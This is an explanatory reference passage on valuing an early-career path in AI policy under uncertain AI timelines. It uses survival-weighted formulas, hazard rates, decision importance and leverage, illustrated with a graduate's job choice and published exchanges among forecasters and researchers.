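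The table leaves out the AI Futures forecast because the November summary gives chances only for the near future. Giving it a quarter of the weight, and keeping the other three forecasts in proportion, would lower any mixture by at most a quarter, even if its chance of AI arriving by 2031 were 100%. The equal-weight figure for the end of 2031 would fall from 70% to no less than 52%.

Track records are one basis for choosing the weights. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. At the end of 2024, AI researchers' median date for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem was about 2054, but AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd says his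 own forecasts were also too slow.

The expert panel's misses are a reason to give it less weight than Metaculus or Ord, as the 3-2-1 mixture does, but not to drop it. Most of the misses concerned benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Those effects are closer to what transformative AI means, so forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may still be right about when transformative AI will arrive.

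Weights should also account for forecasts that rely on the same evidence. METR's report was the largest influence on Lifland and colleagues, and Mowshowitz writes that it influenced many other people too. If the graduate counts five forecasts based on that report as five independent opinions, one error in METR's estimate could distort most of her mixture. She would do better to give the group one weight and divide it among the five.

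## Combining the career ladder with the whole distribution

The graduate now has rough chances of holding each rank, a choice of rank values and a survival probability for every year. One formula combines them into V, the expected value of her career in entry-level years:

V = Σₜ S(t) × [Σᵣ P(r, t) × v(r)]

- t is a year of the career, starting from year 1
- r is a rank
- S(t) is her survival probability for year t
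- P(r, t) is the chance that she holds rank r in year t
- v(r) is the rank value of r
- Σ means "add up", first over the ranks and then over the years

In year 10, she has a 10% chance of holding a junior rank, 47% of holding a middle one and 3% of holding a senior one. With rank values of 1, 3 and 10, the sum in brackets is:

0.10 × 1 + 0.47 × 3 + 0.03 × 10 = 1.81

Her S(10) is 50%, so year 10 adds about 0.9 to V. The same steps give these results for the four years in her table of career chances:

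| Year | Sum over ranks | S(t) | Added to V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.94 | 92% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.68 | 80% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 20 | 1.39 | 20% | 0.3 |

If we interpolate linearly between the calculated years, the total for her first 20 years is about 16. Without an AI deadline it would be about 31, so the deadline cuts the total roughly in half. Her most valuable year is around year 5, long before she has much chance of a senior post.

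### An old formula

Economists use the same formula for people who don't know how long they will live. Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, count the first period of life in full and weight each later one by the chance of surviving into it. The table above weights each year by the chance that AI has not arrived by the end of it, so its weights are slightly lower. With a constant hazard rate h, the table's convention multiplies every career's total by 1 − h, which can't change which career has the highest total. The calculations below use Barro and Friedman's convention.

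Another way to calculate V is to total the career's value for each possible arrival date and average the results. *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models* (Bommier, 2007) shows that the two methods give the same answer. Suppose a career brings 1 unit a year for ten years and 10 units a year after that, and AI is equally likely to arrive at the end of year 5 or the end of year 35. The career's total is 5 in the first case and 260 in the second, for an average of 132.5. The formula counts the first five years in full and the next 30 at half their value, which also gives 132.5.

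The average arrival date in this example is year 20. Someone who planned for that date alone would put the career's value at 110, which is too low. When a career's later years are worth more than its earlier ones, an arrival after the average date adds more value than an arrival equally far before it takes away.

The formula also assumes she picks a path and stays on it. Barro and Friedman find that people who know how long they will live can expect more lifetime wealth, because they can match their training to the time they have. Suppose the alternative is a job that brings 3 units every year from the start. If she knew when AI would arrive, she would take that job if the date was year 5 and the slower career if it was year 35, for an average of 137.5 units. Knowing the date adds only 4%, because the slower career is much better in the late case.

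### The 2022 exchange

In June 2022, Trevor Levin, who was planning a career in AI governance, published *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* ("EAs" are effective altruists). Following this advice could delay a policy career, and Levin estimated in a footnote that each year of delay reduces the career's lifetime impact by 10–20%. He assumed that AI would arrive in roughly 20 years and that a person would get about four promotions by then, each roughly tripling their impact.

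The loss is large because a late starter misses a year at the top of the ladder. With four promotions, the top rank is worth 81 times the bottom one. If the person holds the top rank for the last eight of the 20 years and splits the rest evenly among the lower ranks, losing one top year removes 11% of the total. If they hold it for only the last three years, the loss is 20%. Levin's range therefore covers a reasonable spread of promotion speeds, provided the arrival date is certain.

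Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours replied two days after the post appeared that 20 years is most people's median, so there is a 50% chance that AI arrives later, when the person would be most productive. He suggested assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival instead. With a 5% chance each year, and productivity that grows by 30% a year to a peak of 100 times its starting level, he found that a year's delay reduces expected value by 6.6%.

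Todd concluded that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes someone about 7% more productive afterward or helps them find a path that is 7% better. If the delay instead reduced their expected impact by 17%, in the upper half of Levin's range, the year would have to raise their later impact by 20% to compensate. A year of graduate study or a fellowship could plausibly meet the 7% threshold but not the 20% one.

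The two estimates use different timelines. A constant 5% hazard rate has a median of about 13.5 years, so Todd got a smaller loss from delay even though he assumed that AI would probably come sooner.

Levin welcomed the correction. He had tried to build a model with uncertain inputs but gave up because its results made no sense. He still objected to the constant hazard rate, because he thought the risk was lower for the next decade or so and would rise in the 2030s. Four years later, in *Timelines to what?* (2026), he used a whole distribution and also weighted each period by how much the decisions made in it matter.

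### Why a year's delay costs about as much as the hazard rate

Let u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on be the sums over ranks in the first, second and third years of a career. With a constant hazard rate h and no retirement date, a career that starts now is worth:

V = u₁ + (1 − h)u₂ + (1 − h)²u₃ + …

If the career starts a year later, each term picks up one more factor of 1 − h:

(1 − h)u₁ + (1 − h)²u₂ + (1 − h)³u₃ + … = (1 − h)V

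Waiting a year therefore reduces the career's expected value by exactly the fraction h, whatever the ladder looks like. There is a chance h that AI arrives during that year and wipes out the whole career. If it doesn't, the graduate has the same career ahead of her and faces the same yearly risk as she did a year earlier. Faster promotion raises the value of starting now and the value of starting a year later by the same proportion.

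Most people also retire at some point. If the retirement date stays the same, a late starter loses the final year of the career as well. Let L be the share of V that comes from that final year. The delay cost becomes:

h + (1 − h) × L

For a 40-year career with Todd's inputs, V is about 723 and the final year contributes 13.5, so L is 1.9%. The delay cost is 5% + 0.95 × 1.9%, or 6.8%. Todd's published figure is 6.6%, and a career one or two years longer could explain the difference.

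### A worked example

The following example is original to this reference. It makes Levin's assumptions specific so that both ways of treating the timeline can be applied to the same career. The five ranks have values of 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81. The person spends four years in each of the first four ranks, with promotion certain each time, and then holds the top rank until the end of year 40.

In the first version, AI arrives at the end of year 20. In the second, the hazard rate is a constant 3.4% a year, which keeps the median at 20 years. The third column below shows the sum of the survival probabilities for each group of years. For years 1–4, for example, it is 1 + 0.966 + 0.933 + 0.901 = 3.80.

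| Years | Rank value | Sum of survival probabilities | Value with a constant hazard rate | Value if AI arrives at the end of year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1 | 3.80 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 5–8 | 3 | 3.31 | 9.9 | 12 |
| 9–12 | 9 | 2.88 | 25.9 | 36 |
| 13–16 | 27 | 2.51 | 67.7 | 108 |
| 17–20 | 81 | 2.18 | 176.8 | 324 |
| 21–40 | 81 | 7.34 | 594.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 879 | 484 |

Assuming a fixed date overvalues the first 20 years, at 484 units instead of 284, because it ignores the risk that AI comes early. It also leaves out the 594 units expected after year 20, the median year, which make up about 68% of the career's value. The second error is larger, so the fixed date undervalues the whole career by almost half.

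With the fixed date, a one-year delay removes one year at the top rank:

81 ÷ 484 = 17%

With the constant hazard rate, the final year of the career contributes 81 × 0.259 = 21 units, or 2.4% of V, and the delay cost is:

3.4% + 0.966 × 2.4% = 5.7%

Levin's ladder and Todd's smooth growth give almost the same delay costs as each other. Even a 40-year career with no growth in influence is not far off, unless the arrival date is certain:

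| Path of influence | AI arrives at the end of year 20 | Constant 3.4% a year | Constant 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same every year | 5% | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Triples every four years, up to 81 | 17% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| Grows 30% a year, up to 100 | 17% | 5.7% | 6.8% |

Nearly all of the disagreement between Levin and Todd therefore came from treating the date as certain. Their different assumptions about promotion hardly affected the value lost to a delay, though they matter a great deal when comparing a government career with another career.

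The expected value of 879 is also an average over a very wide range of results. There is a 34% chance that AI arrives by the end of year 12, which would limit the person's total to 52. There is a 25% chance that it doesn't arrive within 40 years, which would bring the total to 2,104. V as it stands doesn't suit someone who would rather have a guaranteed 484 than a gamble averaging 879. Bommier argues that people who dislike this kind of risk discount later years by more than the hazard rate.

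The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that promotions are certain. In the graduate's own table, her chance of a senior rank never rises above 5%, so her yearly influence stays fairly flat and only a third of her 20-year total comes after her median year. Her loss from delay is still about 9%, higher than in the worked example, because her median is ten years instead of 20 and she counts only 20 years of work.

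### When the hazard rate changes

To address Levin's objection, the formula can allow a different hazard rate each year. The loss from delay is then the average of these rates, weighted by each year's share of V. The final year before retirement has a rate of 100%, because someone who starts late loses that year whether or not AI arrives.

This rule also explains the 17%. If AI is certain to arrive at the end of year 20, the hazard rate is zero for the first 19 years and 100% in year 20. Year 20 contributes 81 of the 484 units, so the weighted average hazard rate is 17%.

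Todd tried a rising hazard rate the day after Levin raised the point. He got a delay cost of 8% with a rate of 2% a year for ten years and 7% a year after that. A 40-year career with his growth assumption gives the same answer. Only about 5% of V comes from the first ten years, so the result depends mostly on the 7% rate. The delay cost is higher than with a constant 5% rate, even though the median arrival date is later, at almost 17 years instead of 13.5.

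The larger loss from delay doesn't fully resolve Levin's objection. He was comparing starting a policy career with spending the same year building up the AI safety community, which would produce more technical researchers a few years later. He argued that a constant 5% rate discounts those researchers' early work too heavily and makes the policy career look better than it should.

Whether he was right depends on when the researchers' work pays off. Todd's rising rates increase the chance that AI has not arrived after ten years from 60% to 82%, so research that pays off in year 10 becomes 36% more valuable. The influence a policy career loses from a year's delay also grows by 22%, from 49 units to 60. Switching to these rates therefore favours community building if its results come mostly between about years 7 and 15. If they come in year 5, their value rises by only 17%, and the switch favours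 starting the policy career at once.

Todd added that community building often needs its own discount rate. If the community will eventually stop growing, an extra year of work helps it reach its full size sooner. If it will still be growing exponentially when AI arrives, the extra year is worth roughly the growth rate at that time.

In 2022, Levin said the conventional view was that risk starts low and then rises. By contrast, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (updated October 2026) argues that if AI that can contribute to AI research hasn't arrived by 2028–2032, the yearly chance of it falls substantially, because the computing power and research staff behind AI progress can't keep growing at their current pace much beyond 2030.

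The article assigns a probability of roughly 40% to AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% to a medium scenario before 2036 and 30% to everything else, assuming no major pause. If the first scenario ends in 2029, those weights imply a hazard rate of about 15% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. The article warns that the weights can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

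Reversing Todd's two rates, so that the hazard is 7% a year for ten years and 2% a year after that, lowers the delay cost from 8% to 5%. A high hazard in the next few years has little effect on the delay cost because a new entrant has little influence to lose in those years. It does lower V, and by more for a slow career than for one that gains influence quickly.

As in a mixture of forecasts, the hazard rate also falls over time if the graduate believes in a constant rate but is unsure of its level. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou that covers this case. The average of the possible survival curves can take the form:

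S(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + kt)

This is exact if the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of k. With k at 5%, the median is 20 years, the same as in the worked example. V rises from 879 to 939, and the loss from delay falls from 5.7% to 5.1%. Uncertainty about the rate therefore makes patience slightly more attractive.

### What a delay replaces

So far, a delay has meant a year in which the person does nothing useful before starting at the bottom of the career ladder. Few people spend a year that way. Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, considered a more realistic choice in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023).

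Lawsen began with a Metaculus forecast that gave a 9% chance that AI had already met the site's criteria for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and a 41% chance that it would do so after January 2029, six years later. Excluding the 9%, the chance of AGI arriving after that date is 41 ÷ 91, or 45%. If work after AGI is worthless, a career that starts six years late therefore keeps 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made later work more than 2.2 times as impactful.

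The 45% is exact only if the hazard rate is constant and there is no retirement date. In the forecast Lawsen used, the hazard rate fell from about 12% a year until 2029 to 6% a year from then until 2050. Someone who started in 2029 in a world without advanced AI would therefore face half the earlier yearly risk. If the career's value came mainly 15 years after it started, a six-year delay would leave 69% of it.

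Lawsen also thought the calculation misrepresents a PhD. Students do research, and some of it is useful. A PhD graduate may also start work at a higher level, in which case the degree replaces the most junior years of the career without delaying the later ones.

In the worked example, a four-year degree lowers V by 22% if it delays every rank by four years and the retirement date stays the same. It lowers V by 0.4% if it replaces the four years in the lowest rank and the person then enters the second rank on schedule. Someone deciding whether to study first should therefore find out which grade the degree would let them enter. The entry grade could easily matter more than whether their median forecast for AI is 2033 or 2038.

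Todd replied that Lawsen's calculation understates the urgency because it gives a year of work now the same value as a year of work just before AI arrives. Lawsen agreed that this mattered but noted that the calculation also omits factors that reduce the urgency, such as people being able to aim their work better once they know what advanced AI looks like.

The choice also depends on how easily people can change their plans later. It is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one, so a student can leave if AI starts to look closer. But Lawsen pointed out that news that AI has arrived comes too late to act on, whereas people can still respond to news that it is further away than they thought. This is a reason to give early arrival some extra weight when making plans.

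### A project with a single payoff

The formula is much simpler for a project that pays off all at once, such as the five-year book in Ord's Forethought essay. Only one year has any value, so the two sums disappear:

V = S(5) × v = 0.8 × v

Here v is the value of the book if it comes out in time, and the 0.8 reflects Ord's 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives first. To match the expected value of a project that takes effect immediately, the book has to be 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, times as valuable. A project that takes effect at Ord's median date of 2038 has to be twice as valuable.

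Ord used to think he didn't have time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival. He now thinks that argument is weaker than he believed. But he warns that the chance of being too late is just one factor, because direct work on AI safety and governance may do more good now, while few people are doing it.

Ord lists climbing the ladder in government among actions that take years to pay off. His shortcut works less well for a government career because its value arrives over decades. Without AI, the 40-year career in the worked example would be worth 2,104. The person reaches the top rank at the start of year 17, when the survival probability is 57%. Multiplying 2,104 by that probability gives 1,208. This is more than a third above the correct figure of 879, because most of the years at the top come later, when AI is more likely to have already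 arrived.

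## Weighting years by importance and by leverage

The formula for V counts influence equally in every year before transformative AI arrives and not at all afterward. Neither assumption is very plausible. Congress might pass nothing on AI in one year and set the rules for a decade in the next, and officials might still face hard choices after transformative AI arrives.

### Before and after arrival

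Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to put extra weight on the years before arrival. A superintelligent AI that reliably served human interests could solve some of the problems that very fast AI progress would create, so work on those can wait. Other problems will come up before such a system exists, and some solutions, such as agreements to share power afterward, need work in advance.

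Decisions could also keep mattering for years after arrival. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s under this plan. AI would almost certainly have passed Ord's threshold by then, since one of his examples is AI that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable. The formula for V would therefore count nothing from the mid-2030s on, even though governments would still be deciding how fast AI should advance. The scenario is a proposal, so it doesn't show that such a period is likely.

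A model can handle both problems by replacing S(t) with decision importance, the share of all consequential decisions about AI that falls in a given period. Keeping S(t) as well would discount the later years twice, because an estimate of decision importance already reflects when AI is likely to arrive.

A particular person may have no influence in the years when important decisions are made. If 40% of the important decisions come after 2036, but there is a 50% chance that people will still do the graduate's job then, she should give those years a weight of 20% (40% × 50%).

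### A two-year master's degree

Levin's 2026 model applies decision importance to the common choice between taking an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and spending two years on a master's in public policy before starting in January 2029. In the model, the degree makes each year of work 40% more impactful until the end of 2036, when the rest of the person's record starts to matter more. Their yearly impact is otherwise constant.

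For a planner who looks only at a median AI arrival date at the end of 2033, starting work at once and studying first are equally valuable. Starting at once gives seven years of work before AI arrives. Studying first gives five years, each worth 1.4, which also totals seven.

When Levin uses a whole timeline distribution instead, the degree comes out only slightly ahead. The distribution invented earlier for the graduate gives a similar result. Her survival probabilities for the ten years from 2027 to 2036 add up to 8.0, of which 6.04 comes from the last eight years. Studying first is therefore worth 6.04 × 1.4, or about 8.5, compared with 8.0 for starting work immediately.

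This result depends on the forecast. With a constant hazard rate, the degree breaks even at about 9% a year. At the 11% to 15% implied by the Metaculus forecast, it would be a slight loss.

Levin weights each period by the importance of its decisions, using rough numbers that Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. If importance is spread evenly within each period, the halfway point is the end of 2034, nearly four years after Greenblatt's median date for the full automation of AI research. So on Greenblatt's view, many of the important decisions will still be open when AI can do AI research without people.

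Someone who spends the two years studying misses 15 points of decision importance. The degree's 40% boost applies to the 45 points in the following eight years, so it adds 18 points, for a net gain of three.

Levin explains this by saying that the following years are more important, which is true of their total but not of each year. Each year of study gives up 7.5 points, while each year from 2029 to 2032 is worth 6.25 and each year from 2033 to 2036 is worth 5. The degree comes out ahead because its benefit lasts four times as long as the study, and it would come out further ahead if all ten years mattered equally.

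### Adding leverage

Leverage is how much one person's work changes outcomes if AI arrives on a given timeline, compared with other timelines. Compared with worlds where AI arrives in 2029–2036, Levin gives three times the leverage to worlds where it arrives earlier and a third of the leverage to worlds where it arrives later. He then multiplies each period's decision importance by its leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

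| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Importance × leverage | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The two years of study now lose 45 points and the boost still adds only 18, so the degree is a net loss of 27 points. The next table compares the four methods over the years to 2036, each in its own units.

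| Method | Start work in 2027 | Study first | Boost needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median date | 7 | 7 | 40% |
| The graduate's timeline distribution | 8.0 | 8.5 | 32% |
| Decision importance | 60 | 63 | 33% |
| Decision importance and leverage | 90 | 63 | 100% |

For the degree to break even, it must boost the person's later impact by 15 × L ÷ 45, or L ÷ 3, where L is the leverage of the years before 2029. A 40% boost is just enough when L is 1.2. If L is 3, the degree would have to double the person's later impact.

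A value of 1.2 is very close to no difference. On these inputs, skipping the degree is better if early work has even a quarter more leverage, while taking it is better if early work has no advantage. But the support for Levin's value of 3 is weak. He took the multipliers from the median answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker, and says they could be completely wrong.

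His multiplier for the years after 2036 does not affect the verdict, because the degree's benefit has ended by then. If the benefit were permanent and late leverage were 1/3, the boost would gain another 5.3 points, and the break-even value of early leverage would rise from 1.2 to about 1.6. With late leverage at 1, the break-even value would rise to about 2.3. A permanent benefit alone would therefore not justify the degree if early leverage is 3.

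Useful work during the degree could let the student break even. A student who kept up 60% of a full-time employee's impact would lose only 18 points, exactly what the boost gains. A part-time degree alongside a policy job might meet that standard, but a full-time one with a summer internship probably wouldn't. Levin is on a four-year leave from his master's and doubts he will go back.

### Worlds and periods

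Levin applies his multipliers to periods, although they describe worlds in which AI arrives at different times. Work on export controls in 2027 falls in the early period whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045, but the case for extra leverage on short timelines doesn't apply to it if AI arrives in 2045. Conversely, if AI arrives in 2028, important decisions may still remain in 2030.

A more careful version would split each period's decision importance between worlds. The following split is invented, but its rows add up to Greenblatt's numbers.

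| Period | AI arrives before 2029 | AI arrives later |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 9 | 6 |
| 2029–2036 | 9 | 36 |
| After 2036 | 7 | 33 |

Suppose all work in the early-arrival worlds has a leverage of 3 and all other work has a leverage of 1. The years of study then give up 9 × 3 + 6 = 33 points. The following eight years are worth 9 × 3 + 36 = 63 points, so a 40% boost adds about 25. The degree is still a net loss, but it would now break even with a 52% boost instead of a 100% boost. A 40% boost would be enough to break even if early leverage fell to about 1.6.

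If nearly all the important decisions in an early-arrival world came before 2029, the result would move back toward Levin's. So value after arrival matters even to someone who plans entirely around short timelines.

### The graduate's choice of job

The graduate already has a master's degree, so she is choosing between the Commerce job and the think tank job. With rank values of 1, 3 and 10, her expected influence in government starts at about 1 unit a year and peaks at about 1.8 in year 10. If the years from 2037 to 2046 stand for the whole late period, her average over the 20 years depends on the weights:

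- 1.5 units a year with her survival probabilities
- 1.5 with Greenblatt's decision importance
- 1.3 with decision importance and Levin's leverage

A think tank job worth a steady 1.4 units a year would score lower than Commerce with either of the first two sets of weights and higher with the last. Leverage could decide a close choice for her, but it affects her much less than it affects the prospective student, because even a junior analyst contributes something from the first year.

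### Why early work might count for more

Greenblatt argues that short timelines are neglected. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably start to focus on its risks, and existing projects will have had time to produce results, so one more person will make less difference. He also thinks work aimed at short timelines is easier to target, because the companies, countries, political leaders and technical methods involved will probably be ones people can already identify.

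He adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI takes longer, while work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives sooner. An analyst who learns how chip export controls work in 2027 will still know it in 2035, but a plan written in 2027 for governing AI in 2045 may rest on wrong guesses about the technology and who controls it.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* adds that plans are easier to change if AI arrives late than if it arrives early, which is the option-value argument Lawsen made about PhDs. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as negotiating some international agreements or building a community, because nobody can rush it at the end.

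Greenblatt also thinks short timelines are riskier, and that most work does more good where the risk is higher. Whether the second claim holds depends on how high the risk is. Suppose a good policy improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by 10%, whatever those odds are. The invented figures below compare an optimist with a pessimist.

| | Chance of catastrophe, early AI | Reduction from the policy | Chance of catastrophe, late AI | Reduction from the policy |
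|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 1.5 points | 2% | 0.2 points |
| Pessimist | 99% | 0.1 points | 80% | 1.6 points |

The optimist should concentrate on early AI, because there is little danger to remove if AI comes late, while the pessimist should concentrate on late AI, because the situation is nearly hopeless if AI comes early. Delaney calls these positions "firefighting" and "playing to your outs". Two people could therefore have the same timeline distribution, agree that early AI is more dangerous, and still disagree about whether their work matters more if AI comes early or late.

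Delaney finds the reasons to focus on early AI somewhat stronger and suggests planning around the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of arriving. For the graduate, that date is in year 7, while her median is year 10. In year 7 she would have a fair chance of holding a middle rank but almost no chance of holding a senior one, so under this rule she would favor posts where middle-ranking staff have real influence.

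The rule is convenient, but like planning around a median, it ignores everything after the chosen date. Delaney calls it very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all timelines. The option-value argument also needs its own calculation. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists choosing a plan to minimise regret instead of maximising impact as a common error. A fear of being caught unprepared is easily mistaken for an estimate of leverage.

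The right emphasis varies between people even if their forecasts are identical. Delaney thinks people already in key government roles should focus more on very early AI, and high-school students more on late AI. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd similarly cited the difference in leverage between a new graduate and a senior official as a reason to consider career stage when planning. The graduate is much closer in career stage to the student than to the official. Many people in AI policy are still junior and gaining influence quickly, which Delaney lists as a reason to give later timelines more weight.

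### Why later arrival might raise the stakes

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, argues that most discussions of leverage leave out how much the future is worth if the work succeeds. Preventing an AI takeover does less good if a small group of people then seizes power. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is therefore the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the expected value of a future without one.

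Taylor and MacAskill compare worlds in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assume that nearly all of the future's value lies in outcomes close to the best possible, and that such an outcome requires four things to go right. Each author estimated the four probabilities separately.

| Taylor's estimate / MacAskill's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
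| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other major catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| No failure in reflecting on values or bargaining between them | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| Published value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

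Each row assumes that the ones above it went well, so the last row should be the product of the other four. Apart from small differences, it is, except in Taylor's column for 2045, where the product is 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 on Taylor's estimates from 93% to 75% but does not change the order.

The future is worth 29% more with automation by 2035 than by 2027 on Taylor's published figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. For someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world, preventing a takeover in the 2027 world is therefore the better aim only if they could reduce the risk there by at least about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's.

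Taylor and MacAskill give two main reasons for the pattern. Very early automation would probably lead to a faster and more chaotic acceleration, which makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Very late automation makes it more likely that an authoritarian government, such as China's, leads AI development. Their middle scenario partly avoids both problems.

Taylor and MacAskill both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the 2027 future the most valuable. Almost all of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows on values and on reflection and bargaining. The first two rows alone would make the later future worth only about 4% more on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her last two probabilities guesses, and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his estimate for reflection and bargaining.

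If Levin's multiplier of 3 measures only how much more risk a person can remove on short timelines, adjusting for the value of the future lowers it to 2.3 on Taylor's figures or 1.9 on MacAskill's. Both are above the master's degree's break-even value of 1.2, so the degree still has the lower expected value. It would have the higher expected value if the unadjusted multiplier were below about 1.5 on Taylor's figures or 1.9 on MacAskill's. This is only a rough check because the two models use different dates.

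#### Direct work, funding and the long run

Taylor and MacAskill think that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research is automated in two to ten years. Researchers and policymakers who already understand the issues and can start immediately should focus on the early end of that range, because skilled people will be scarce.

Funders should give more weight to later timelines. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years because building organisations and training researchers takes time. A slower acceleration might also let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour that humans still control.

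Taylor and MacAskill argue that people who want to improve the long-run future in other ways, such as by preventing coups or helping societies reason better, should focus on timelines of ten years or more. That work matters only if humanity avoids an AI takeover, and they think humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI comes later. They are unsure whether a later arrival makes the work itself easier or harder. If the work is equally effective on every timeline, early leverage falls below 1 and the degree's advantage grows. At an early leverage of 0.5, a boost of 17% would be enough.

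A government career fits into more than one of these groups. A new analyst does direct work, though without much context at first, and her junior years are also an investment in later influence. Taylor and MacAskill think supporting candidates for junior political offices is more valuable on longer timelines, because those offices lead to more powerful ones. The same reasoning applies to the senator's office and to a GS-9 job at Commerce.

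They also expect government control of AI projects to become more likely as timelines lengthen. They count this against longer timelines, because the AI safety community has closer ties to today's AI companies than it would have to a government project. For someone already inside the government, government control could be an advantage.

Part of the dispute comes from measuring leverage for a community rather than for one person. Taylor and MacAskill note that the effective altruism community, which has supplied many of the people and much of the money for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight years at that pace would multiply its resources by two to six. The community could then accomplish more if AI came in 2035 than in 2027, even if each member accomplished less because more people were doing similar work. The graduate needs to know her own contribution rather than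 the community's total, which is more relevant to a funder planning a budget.

### Policy windows

All of these models treat influence as accumulating steadily through a period. An August 2026 essay on planning careers in AI policy argues that most of a person's impact may instead come in a few windows that nobody can reliably predict. According to the essay, ordinary career planning assumes roughly two points of impact a year for more than 30 years. The essay argues that people should instead plan for a short, chaotic period if AI can fully take over AI research within one to four years.

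The essay's main comparison is with March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to Covid. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years preparing pandemic plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. They were not always the most qualified epidemiologists. The essay therefore recommends doing slow preparatory work now while keeping the contacts and flexibility to act when an opportunity arises. It describes a six-year PhD as a terrible choice under these conditions.

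AI policy has already had at least one moment of this kind. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* describes Washington a few weeks after Anthropic revealed Mythos, an AI model that was not yet public and had extraordinary hacking abilities. Newcomers, some of them powerful, had begun to pay attention to advanced AI, and a reset of AI policy seemed to be under way. Its direction was still unclear, so being present did not guarantee getting a good policy adopted.

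Slow preparation can determine what governments can do when a policy window opens. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) notes that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. He says safety advocates, including Anthropic, which he leads, have therefore often pushed for measures that would allow a quicker response later, such as transparency laws and collecting data on AI's effects on jobs. Someone has to draft and administer these measures before there is much public interest in them.

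Unpredictable windows do not by themselves change a career's expected value. A job that brings one unit of influence every year and a job with a 10% chance each year of a window worth 10 units both have an expected total of 10 units over a decade. The second job has a 35% chance of producing nothing in that time, but spending two of those years on study reduces the expected total by two units in either case.

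Windows do change the calculation if they cluster in certain years, which decision importance can capture, or if some jobs make them easier to use. Suppose a window opens in one year out of five and is worth 20 units to anyone who can act on it. An analyst whose managers can quickly reassign her can act on half of these windows, and gains an average of two units a year. An analyst tied to a routine program can act on a tenth of them, and gains 0.4. Both might have the same grade and salary, so a model based on rank alone would leave out this fivefold difference.

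Levin calls a master's a relatively flexible investment because it is still useful if AI doesn't arrive before 2029. A student who can take leave when an opportunity arises also loses less by studying than one who can't. But an employer filling an urgent post may prefer someone who already has a security clearance and knows the office.

### Can a newcomer catch up in a year?

The August essay's most encouraging claim for the graduate is that people have gone from knowing very little to being top experts in a niche of AI policy, and contributing significantly, within 12 months. Its author knows many such people and thinks many other motivated newcomers could do the same. This might be possible because many questions in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start, and a focused person can read nearly everything on some of them in a few months.

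The examples are all successes, so they show that a fast rise is possible but not how often it happens. If 20 people became experts within a year, the success rate might be 50% (40 people tried) or 2% (1,000 tried). Those who tried and failed are much less likely to have met the essay's author through policy work. The examples from March 2020 have the same problem, because they omit people who prepared for a crisis that never came. The essay warns readers that they are not the fast risers and should look for their own advantages.

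80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* is more cautious about beginners. It suggests that people with some work experience typically spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field before they apply for jobs. People at the start of their careers might get an entry-level job or fellowship right away, but otherwise it suggests one to three years of preparation. The 12-month claim is compatible with this advice only for the most fortunate beginners.

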